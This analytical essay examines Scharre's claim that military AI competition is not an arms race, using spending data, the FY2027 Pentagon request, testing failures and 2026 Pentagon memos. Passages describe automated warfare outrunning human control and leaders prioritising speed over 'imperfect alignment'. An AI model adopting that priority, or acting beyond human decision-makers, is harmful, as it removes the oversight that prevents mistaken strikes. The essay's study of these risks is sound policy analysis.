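# Paul Scharre's "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" and its critics

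## What Scharre argued in 2021

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* is a twelve-page article about military competition in artificial intelligence (AI), published in June 2021 in the Texas National Security Review, a journal of strategy and international security. Scharre, an American defence analyst, argues that states are competing to put AI to military use, but that this competition is not an arms race as scholars of war usually define one. He still considers the competition dangerous, because it could speed up war until humans no longer control it and could push armed forces to field AI systems before testing them properly. The article is about military uses of AI, while much of the later argument about an "AI race" concerns frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, which come mostly from private companies. A conclusion about one does not automatically apply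 to the other.

Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and later led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to his interviewer on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By 2021 he was vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Parts of the article come from his doctoral thesis, "Autonomous Weapons and Stability", which may be why so much of the article is about controlling escalation.

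### The talk of a race

By then, people had used the phrase "AI arms race" to support two opposite causes. AI and robotics researchers used it in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, announced at a conference in July 2015. They warned that "a global arms race is virtually inevitable" if any major power pushes ahead with AI weapons. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and the researchers wanted to ban offensive ones that are beyond meaningful human control. They were alarmed partly by how cheap such weapons would be. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they argued, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

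Pentagon officials also used the phrase "arms race" when asking for more military AI. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, then under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a Washington conference that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". He meant this as a complaint, although the words alone agree with Scharre. According to C4ISRNET (2018), a defence technology news site, he went on to say that America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning and that "it's time we did as well". He was thinking of drone swarms, one of which had attacked a Russian air base in Syria that January. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, quoted him doubting that existing defences could deal with 103 drones, let alone 1,000. Will Roper, the Air Force's chief acquisition officer, wrote in Wired in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China".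 Foreign Policy (2019) quoted Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, telling a debate audience that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

Others had objected to the label "arms race" before Scharre. The analyst Elsa Kania questioned it in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) and called for a different framing of the debate. Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejected it outright in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, his introduction to the issue containing her essay, John Mecklin (2019) quotes her central argument that competition in research, adoption and deployment across all sectors of several economies "is not really an arms race", and that describing it in military terms could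 bring about policies that "escalate rivalry between states". Scharre opens his argument by quoting Roff. He proposes the security dilemma as a better description, but Chris Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) had already described how AI might produce one.

Scharre had also published both of his warnings separately. In September 2018 he wrote in Foreign Policy that "a flash war would be downright disastrous", meaning a conflict that machines escalate faster than people can follow. In *Killer Apps*, an April 2019 Foreign Affairs essay subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", he argued that a country had less to fear from falling behind in AI than from the perception of a race, because that perception would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems. In the same essay he criticized Griffin's remark for showing no concern about the risks. By 2021 he had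 stopped using "AI arms race" in its usual sense and based both warnings on the same theory.

### A general-purpose technology in a security dilemma

Scharre describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, the internal combustion engine or computer networks, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank. He grants that states may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, and he thinks the stakes of such a contest are very high, citing the industrial revolution as evidence. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land surface.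 If AI follows that pattern, the larger national advantages will come from its civilian uses, through productivity and growth, and military power will follow from those.

Scharre's first step is weaker than it seems, because states can race to build weapons from a technology that also has peaceful uses. He acknowledges this when he discusses the militaries that are trying to do so. His case against calling the competition an arms race therefore rests on his second step, which concerns military spending. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of rival states, driven by their rivalry, and finds military AI spending far too small to qualify "at present", so his conclusion is about 2021 and could change. It also does little to address the fear behind the 2015 letter, since weapons that are dangerous because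 they are cheap could spread widely without much effect on a defence budget.

Scharre argues that states are in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond. He quotes the definition in Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a standard work in international relations. Jervis starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A government that arms purely for its own protection cannot prove that it will never attack, so its neighbour arms as well, and each takes the other's preparations as a sign of hostility. Two states that want only safety can therefore become enemies and even go to war. For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Scharre does not apply these tests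 to AI, but offensive and defensive uses of such a general-purpose technology look hard to tell apart, because the same software may guide either kind of system.

Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, pointed to a gap in Jervis's account of why arming should hurt the state that starts it. Suppose state A arms and becomes safer, and state B arms in reply and takes back some of what A gained. Jervis explains why A is now less safe than it was just after its build-up, but not why it should be less safe than before it began. If B's reply cancels only part of the gain, A is still safer than when it started. Scharre accepts the point and adds that a less secure rival can be useful, since it may be easier to deter and the balance of power in a region may shift in A's favour. Making a rival insecure harms A only when the rival's response leaves A worse off than if it had not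 armed.

Scharre describes two ways that can happen. The familiar one is waste, where both sides spend heavily without changing the military balance and have less to spend at home. This can hardly be the main worry if military AI budgets are as small as he says. The other is that the competition makes war itself worse. His example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared what France was developing. Once the weapon was in use, soldiers on both sides suffered more and neither side gained a significant military advantage. Because both sides could make the weapon, fear of the other's research was enough to bring this about without a large budget.

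Scharre sees two ways AI could lead to a similar loss. First, states that believe they are in a race may cut testing before fielding AI systems and accept more accidents, a pattern he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. Second, the speed at which these systems fight could lead to such a loss.

### The arms race in speed

Scharre thought that, given the limits of AI in 2021, humans and machines working together would make the best decisions, but that machines alone would decide faster. If one side hands some of its decisions to machines in order to react sooner, he argued, its opponent becomes less secure while it still waits for human approval. The opponent then automates too, even if it would have preferred to keep people in charge. Neither side gains an advantage over the other, and the first now has a reason to automate further.

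Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, described the problem in 2016. If "our competitors go to Terminators" while American machines are still only helping humans, he said, and the Terminators turn out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" The words "even if they're bad" are essential to the argument, because if quick decisions won only when they were also good, a military could keep its people in charge and wait for the rival's machines to blunder. It loses that option when a poor decision made at once beats a better one made too late.

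Navies and armies already rely on automatic systems to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, because no human could react in time. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such defences date to at least the 1980s and that the American Patriot system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. These systems do a narrow task, and people decide when to switch them on. He fears that machine control will expand, over several decades by his estimate, to cover swarms of drones and the selection of new targets along an entire front. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that speed matters as much in those wider decisions as it does against a missile seconds from impact. The article gives no example of a military that handed over such decisions because a rival had done so first.

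If the zone did widen far enough, Scharre expects the nature of war to change. Some Chinese writers describe a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outruns human decision-making, and some Americans use the term "hyperwar". Political leaders would then have forces that act faster than the leaders can decide. Fighting could escalate more quickly or spread more widely than anyone intended, and an order to limit or stop it might come too late. On the podcast, Scharre said that a commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and they will work out what that means on the spot. He was not confident that an AI system would grasp the consequences of its actions in the same way. As another example of human judgment, he described Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles one night in 1983. Petrov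 knew that the system was new and thought that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, so he reported a malfunction.

Scharre's closest parallel is the stock market. Trading firms automated to gain milliseconds on each other, and their programs have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge before anyone can step in. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading for a fixed time when a price moves too fast. These work because regulators can impose them on every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping. War has no such regulator, so the states fighting would have to arrange any pause themselves, each risking that the other had not really stopped. Jervis expects cooperation to be hardest in a situation close to this one, where a state that holds back suffers badly if its rival does not. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare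 sounded appealing, but added, "I don't know how you do that in practice".

Scharre calls this contest an "arms race in speed". The usage comes from biology. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote in 1979 of arms races between predators and prey, in which better camouflage favours sharper eyesight and sharper eyesight favours still better camouflage, an "unstable runaway escalation" that may leave neither species ahead. Scharre acknowledges that security scholars use the term differently, but he finds the biological sense useful. The title of his article is therefore broader than its argument. He denies that military AI is an arms race in spending but warns that it could become one in the biologists' sense. A month after the article appeared, Government Matters introduced an interview with him under the headline *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), which conveys little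 of this distinction.

The mechanism Scharre describes can arise between any states that fear each other, as Germany and France did over gas. He offers the United States and China as an example of rivals who meet most of Wallace's conditions, and he addresses much of his advice to Washington. The article also covers more than safety. Better testing would help a good deal with unreliable systems but much less with speed. A military could test each of its systems thoroughly and still not know how they would behave against an enemy's systems, which, as Scharre pointed out on the podcast, it cannot try out beforehand.

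## Does military AI spending amount to an arms race?

Scharre's claim that there is no AI arms race depends on Wallace's 1979 definition. To find out whether arms races make war more likely, Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 in *Arms Races and Escalation*. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71. In Wallace's work, then, calling a competition an arms race means warning that the next crisis may end in war.

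### Wallace's conditions

Under Wallace's definition, as Scharre sets it out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an arms race requires rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time, and because of their rivalry rather than unrelated domestic forces. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. A state that modernises its forces with a new technology is therefore not racing unless its spending also grows abnormally fast, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

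Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth is above 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. A military budget doubles in almost 16 years at 4.5 per cent a year, in about seven at 10 per cent and in about three at 25 per cent.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of interdependence and comparable capabilities, but he argues that they do not meet the spending condition. He cites an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a data and news service, that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre calls such estimates crude because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles. The estimate also leaves out the cost of buying and running AI systems. In October 2025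 he still said that the competition was "clearly not an arms race", this time citing a share of about 1 per cent.

Wallace measured how fast a state's total military spending grows, whereas Scharre's figures show AI's share of that spending at one moment. A country could spend 0.7 per cent of its military budget on AI and still be in an arms race if it were rapidly increasing its spending on missiles and ships. Its AI spending could also double every year from a small base with little effect on the total.

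AI's share of military spending is too small for AI to be driving an arms race. If everything else in a $700 billion budget grew at a normal 4.5 per cent, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to about $44 billion in a single year, nearly a ninefold increase, to lift total growth to 10 per cent. Nothing like that was happening in 2021. Scharre gives no figure for China, but he does not strictly need one, because Wallace's test requires abnormal spending by both states and fails if either state's spending is normal.

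Scharre's historical examples raise a problem for measuring an arms race by total military spending. He cites the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race of the Cold War as classic cases, and historians named both after a kind of weapon. The growth test could likewise be applied to military AI spending alone, but it would then be too easy to pass, because almost any new military technology starts near zero and grows by more than 10 per cent a year for a while. A sensible test would also require the spending to be large enough to matter to the rival.

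### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, came much closer to passing such a test. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the department asked for $1.5 trillion, with $1.15 trillion to come through the yearly appropriations bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets Congress pass spending outside those bills with a simple majority in the Senate. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senator Coons statement on President Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget request* (2026), put the increase at 44 per cent. That would remain above Wallace's threshold after any plausible allowance for inflation.

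The most startling item was a request for up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a team that the Pentagon set up in 2025 to find and test drones and the software that coordinates them. That was roughly 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received for fiscal 2026. Much of the increase comes from which account the Pentagon put the money in. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the whole department the year before. It now sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack. If the two categories are roughly alike, the department-wide request grew about fourfold.

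The request also included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, which connect the different armed services. As shares of the whole, the sums are:

- Autonomous Warfare Group: $54.6 billion ÷ $1,500 billion = 3.6 per cent
- Both items together: $113.1 billion ÷ $1,500 billion = 7.5 per cent

The two items together represent at most 7.5 per cent, because they may overlap. Software that directs a group of drones, for example, could belong under either heading. Both items also cover much more than AI. Drone spending includes airframes, motors and explosives, and some drones are flown remotely by a human and have little AI on board. Command systems need radios, networks and data centres whether or not they use machine learning. But neither figure includes AI inside aircraft, ships and missiles. The shares therefore cannot be compared with Scharre's 0.7 per cent, which covered only AI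 research, and they do not show that military AI spending grew fivefold or tenfold in seven years.

These figures do weaken Scharre's argument about scale. A 44 per cent increase to $1.5 trillion implies a budget of about $1.04 trillion the year before. The extra $40 billion for autonomy would have added almost four percentage points to that budget's growth, nearly as much as Wallace expected an entire military budget to grow in a normal year. If Congress had agreed to the increase, it would have been hard to keep arguing that the spending was too small to count.

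Even then, autonomy would have made up only about 9 per cent of the total increase. Most of the rest had little to do with AI. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, breaks down the $350 billion. It lists $113 billion for the defence industry, including over $48 billion for critical minerals, and $47 billion for munitions. About $103 billion was for "next-generation technology and autonomy", which covers AI, low-cost autonomous systems and defences against drones. If this was an American arms build-up, it was mainly a general one that included AI.

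### What Congress kept

The autonomy money had only been requested, and nearly all of it was in the part of the budget least likely to pass. More than $53 billion of the group's nearly $55 billion depended on reconciliation, according to Defense One (2026). In Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026), a Pentagon official said the department chose reconciliation because it allows more freedom over when to commit the money and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. But CSIS pointed out that the Pentagon had published little about what the money would buy, which would make it hard for Congress to oversee.

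Congress resisted. Leading Senate appropriators opposed a procedure that bypassed them, and in July the House passed a budget plan with $60 billion for all defence instead of $350 billion. Senate Republicans revived the larger figure after losing the November midterm elections. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans said the figure had no chance without matching spending cuts, although the Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an "option". On 21 November Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, told reporters, "We're out of time for reconciliation". He expected a final budget closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, probably in 2027, according to a Breaking Defense report carried on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

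The ordinary appropriations bills contain far less for the group. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion, the amount the Pentagon requested outside reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill that it released in November, lists "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion". The wording doesn't make clear whether the $3 billion includes the $1 billion. The Senate committee therefore kept either 5.5 or 7.3 per cent of the original $54.6 billion, and it spread the money across the armed services. The total would still be at least 13 times what the group received for 2026. But the committee's total allocation for drones and defences against them, $6.2 billion, is about 0.6 per cent of its $1.073 trillion bill.

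The Senate Appropriations Committee did move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the yearly budget, by far the largest part of it for missiles and other munitions. The committee gives its reasons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It complains that manufacturers will not invest in new production on the basis of "one-time infusions of cash", and adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation act almost a year after Congress passed it. Wallace's test concerns money that governments actually spend, so even if a reconciliation bill had passed, it might have taken years to affect the result.

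By late November neither chamber had passed its defence bill, and a stopgap law was funding the Pentagon until 11 December. According to CSIS, such a law generally keeps programme funding at the previous year's level and, without a specific exception, prevents the department from starting new programmes or speeding up production.

The total budget's growth rate depends on which figure is used for the earlier year. DefenseScoop reported a proposed 22.6 per cent increase in the department's general funding, which is well into Wallace's range for an arms race. But $1.15 trillion would be only about 10 per cent more, before inflation, than the $1.04 trillion implied by Coons's 44 per cent. The difference probably depends on whether the earlier year's figure includes the one-time money of 2025. If Coons is right about the final figure, growth from $1.04 trillion could be even lower.

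The Pentagon has started planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for the money. On 30 November, two officials issued a memo setting deadlines for the command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. They want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a policy bill that would create one for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

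### China's spending and the question of cause

An American surge in spending would still not be an arms race in Wallace's sense unless a rival's spending were surging too. China's government announced defence budget increases of 6.6 to 7.1 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, and 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Chinese inflation was close to zero in the later years, so real growth was probably near 7 per cent, which is above the rate Wallace treats as normal but below his rate for an arms race. The official budget omits a good deal, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's true military spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher. Including the hidden spending would raise growth to Wallace's arms-race rate only if that spending were growing much faster than the official budget.

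Estimates of China's military AI spending are few and old. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021) examined 343 AI equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had made public in 2020. They judged that the military was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a little under 1 per cent of China's announced defence budget, similar to the American share that Scharre cited. Secret contracts could make the true figure much larger, and an estimate for one year cannot show whether spending is growing.

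On this evidence, military spending does not meet the condition of simultaneous abnormal growth, mainly because China's growth has been so steady. The result does not depend on Wallace's exact threshold. Paul Diehl, one of the critics Scharre lists in a footnote, counted a mutual build-up when both states' spending had grown by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. China falls just short of that rate, and the United States does not meet it either. Senate appropriators complain that recent US budget requests had not even kept up with inflation, and that the 2026 request confined real growth to one-time money. The fiscal 2027 request is large, but Diehl's test requires three years of growth.

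The American request has several causes. The Senate Appropriations Committee names China first among the threats that justify its bill, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it also points to the thin munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 exposed. When the Pentagon presented the drone budget, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney cited the fighting in Ukraine and the need to match its speed and low cost. Party politics also influenced the form of the request, as the White House budget office said it wanted to separate "Republican priorities from Democrat waste". Rivalry with China is clearly one cause, but the documents do not show the United States raising its AI spending because China had raised its own.

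### Other definitions and what they predict

Scharre's conclusion is less secure without Wallace's definition of an arms race. He acknowledges that scholars use different thresholds and that some use none, but maintains that definitions commonly require rapid growth in military spending or forces. Colin Gray's well-known 1971 definition, which Scharre also cites in a footnote, is looser. It requires adversaries to be rapidly increasing or improving their weapons, taking into account what the other side is doing or may do. Two armies that kept their budgets flat while quickly replacing ordinary drones with autonomous ones could be in an arms race under Gray's definition but not Wallace's.

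Diehl objected that Wallace multiplied the two sides' growth rates together, so a surge by one state could look like a race between two. Using his own measure, he found in 1983 that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars he studied began without a mutual build-up. If Diehl is right, an arms race in military AI would be less alarming than Wallace's figures suggest, but ruling one out would offer little reassurance about war.

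Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Scharre cites for the comparison between AI and electricity, drew a different conclusion from it. In *The Algorithms of August*, a September 2018 article in Foreign Policy, he expected many AI arms races instead of a single military one, as countries and sometimes violent groups developed algorithms for particular tasks. This view fits the 2027 request better than a single total does, because spending on drones and on defences against them could spiral while other military uses of AI hardly grew. But with so many possible races, someone looking for one will probably find it. The idea becomes a real prediction only when it is tied to a particular pair of states and a particular weapon, with evidence that each state is reacting to the other.

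In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Stefka Schmid and colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race". Signs of such a race are most likely to appear outside the defence budget, in research funding, industrial subsidies and export controls on advanced chips. A state could compete intensely in those areas while its military spent little on AI. The term is less useful for judging whether armed forces will field unsafe systems, since a government can subsidise chip factories without changing how its army tests drones.

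Scharre later described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", a contest over which military makes better use of AI that both can obtain. If he is right, the two sides should end up with similar technology but differ in how well they fight with it, because one has better training, organisation and data. Spending would then be a poor measure of who was ahead. The planned American command is a change one would expect in such a competition, since its purpose is to get drones into use across the armed forces faster. Part of its mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. An army that succeeded at this could gain a large advantage with only a modest rise in its budget, which Wallace's test would not detect.

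## How competition could make military AI less safe

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warns of a race to the bottom on safety. Such a race does not require large budgets, because a military can field an unready system cheaply and saves money by skipping tests.

### From rivalry to untested systems

The argument starts with how machine learning fails. In ordinary software, engineers write a program's rules and can check them. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, so there are no written rules to check, and it may fail in situations the examples did not cover. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) describes how US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A test in which people simply walked up to the camera would have missed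 the flaw.

Armed forces check whether a system works as intended through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that engineers could readily apply existing checks to deep neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind most of the recent progress in AI. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Developers also keep changing their models, so testing once before fielding is not enough. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) quotes a national commission that wanted testing to continue through deployment and maintenance.

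Testing takes time, and fear of a rival makes delay harder to accept. An official who holds back a system for six months of tests has to consider that the other side might use something similar in the meantime. The official must weigh that risk against the risk of accidents, whose likelihood nobody knows because the tests are meant to determine it.

Scharre adds that institutions under pressure can distort their view of risk. Sociologists have attributed the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, to NASA managers gradually coming to treat a known fault as normal. An official who fields an unready system may therefore sincerely believe it is ready.

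### What the V-22 and the F-35 prove

Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests.

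The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, which Frank Kendall, later the Pentagon's top acquisition official, called "acquisition malpractice". Yet the aircraft took 25 years from initial idea to first operational deployment.

Both cases show that a rich military with elaborate testing rules will skip or postpone tests when a deadline is near. But the pressure came from domestic budgets and schedules, and Scharre does not say that foreign competition contributed to it. He infers that rivalry would add similar pressure. That is plausible, but rivalry could also have the opposite effect, because expecting a war gives a programme manager a reason to make sure the weapon works, which a funding deadline does not.

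Scharre also cites accident figures to show how much risk armed forces tolerate. From 2006 to 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the services. Even in Iraq and Afghanistan, they accounted for 19 and 16 per cent of deaths respectively. These figures cover accidents of every kind, so they show a general tolerance of danger but little about new technology.

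In a footnote, Scharre mentions an exception, the US Navy's submarine force, whose strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, has kept accidents extremely rare. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, during the Cold War, after losing the submarine Thresher. Soviet and later Russian submarines had a much higher accident rate. The two fleets were competing, so rivalry alone cannot explain either fleet's safety record.

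### When cutting tests pays

This example uses invented numbers to show when rivalry would make cutting tests attractive. Suppose states A and B each choose either to test a new system fully or to cut testing and field it early. Higher numbers are better, and A's result is listed first.

| | B tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

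If B tests, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had tested.

These numbers leave out the harm a state suffers from accidents with its own untested systems. Suppose that harm is 2. Cutting then gives A only 2 if B tests and 0 if B cuts, so A does better by testing in both cases. The same is true for any harm above 1. But if A's government underestimates the harm and puts it below 1, it will still cut, and if B makes the same mistake, both end up with 0.

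The argument therefore depends on whom accidents harm and whether anyone notices the harm. Nobody can overlook a crash that kills an aircraft's crew. Software that wrongly marks a building as a military target may kill people in another country, and the officers who relied on it may never learn of the mistake. If Scharre is right, competition should reduce safety more in targeting software than in aircraft, although his examples are aircraft.

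Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can move faster by giving up safety. The first to finish wins, but a disaster ruins everyone. The danger grows with hostility between the teams, and it can grow with the number of teams. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to take risks. The model fits military AI less well because no single drone or program wins the contest permanently. Still, it suggests that the transparency Scharre recommends should cover how a state tests its systems rather than how capable they are.

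### The case that militaries are too slow to race

One objection to the race-to-the-bottom argument is that commanders want weapons that work and armed forces are slow to adopt anything new. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives plenty of evidence for this. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Danger made that captain more cautious, the opposite of what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

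Scharre replies that a programme can be slow overall and still skip tests at one stage, as the F-35 did. The Replicator drone programme supports his point. It ran late, yet most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, a model already known to have struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Steckler writes that the Switchblade struggled because its initial testing was too limited.

Testing can also catch the effects of haste. THAAD, an American missile-defence system, repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The tests kept the unready system out of service, and the military did not field it until 2008.

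Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve a drone, and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because the people who suffer from a failure see it at once and can switch to another model. So shorter testing before fielding does not always reduce safety. Steckler doubts that the approach would suit fully autonomous weapons, whose failures could do far more harm.

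### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy. Parts of it resemble what Scharre warned about. Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its developers or users intend. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he calls for monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

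Hegseth is less clear about testing. He wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Taken literally, this means removing whatever holds up testing, which could improve it. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements unless Congress has written them into law. The magazine Inkstick criticized the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", though he does not ask for any count of accidents or errors.

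Hegseth's memorandum calls the effort a race five times without naming a rival country, and describes it as "fueled by" the pace of innovation in America's private sector. The memorandum is good evidence that race language and impatience with safeguards go together, but weaker evidence for the security dilemma, in which the haste would be a response to China's actions. Much of the pressure is domestic, as it was with the V-22's funding deadline.

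Other measures also favor speed. Breaking Defense (2025) obtained a draft memo that tied acquisition executives' incentive pay partly to delivery time and let them make trade-offs "that prioritize time-to-field". A later naval strategy repeats Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment and calls for AI agents on warships, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, makes a serious argument that accepting more risk when buying weapons can reduce the risk in operations later. A soldier may die because a useful system is still being tested. Whether the argument is right depends on how often the untested system fails, which only testing or combat can show.

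### Fewer people to check

Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office in May 2025. The office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. It had 94 staff, according to Military Times (2025), and the order allowed it 46. Hegseth wrote that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he also expected to save $300 million a year.

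The Pentagon has since reversed part of the cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office also oversaw about a third fewer programmes in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, down from 265 to 173, and GAO gives several reasons for the drop. GAO also asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes, where Scharre would most expect shortcuts.

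The armed services carry out the tests themselves, so having fewer overseers does not necessarily mean fewer tests. But the Pentagon loses a second opinion from people who do not answer to the programme. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that such checks have repeatedly exposed flaws that others missed. Both men used to run the office and have an obvious attachment to it. Supporters of speed should still consider their argument that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. If so, a state that cuts testing may never gain the extra point it gets in the invented example.

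### AI in the war with Iran

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in their campaign against Iran. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. An official told Steckler's source that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

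Such software only advises, and people still approve the strikes. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that developers and the military may not have tested commercial models enough for this use. Bad data or a faulty model can still lead to an attack on the wrong target, even when a human is formally in charge. The worst known error of the campaign was an American airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler reported in August that the strike was under formal investigation and does not attribute it to AI.

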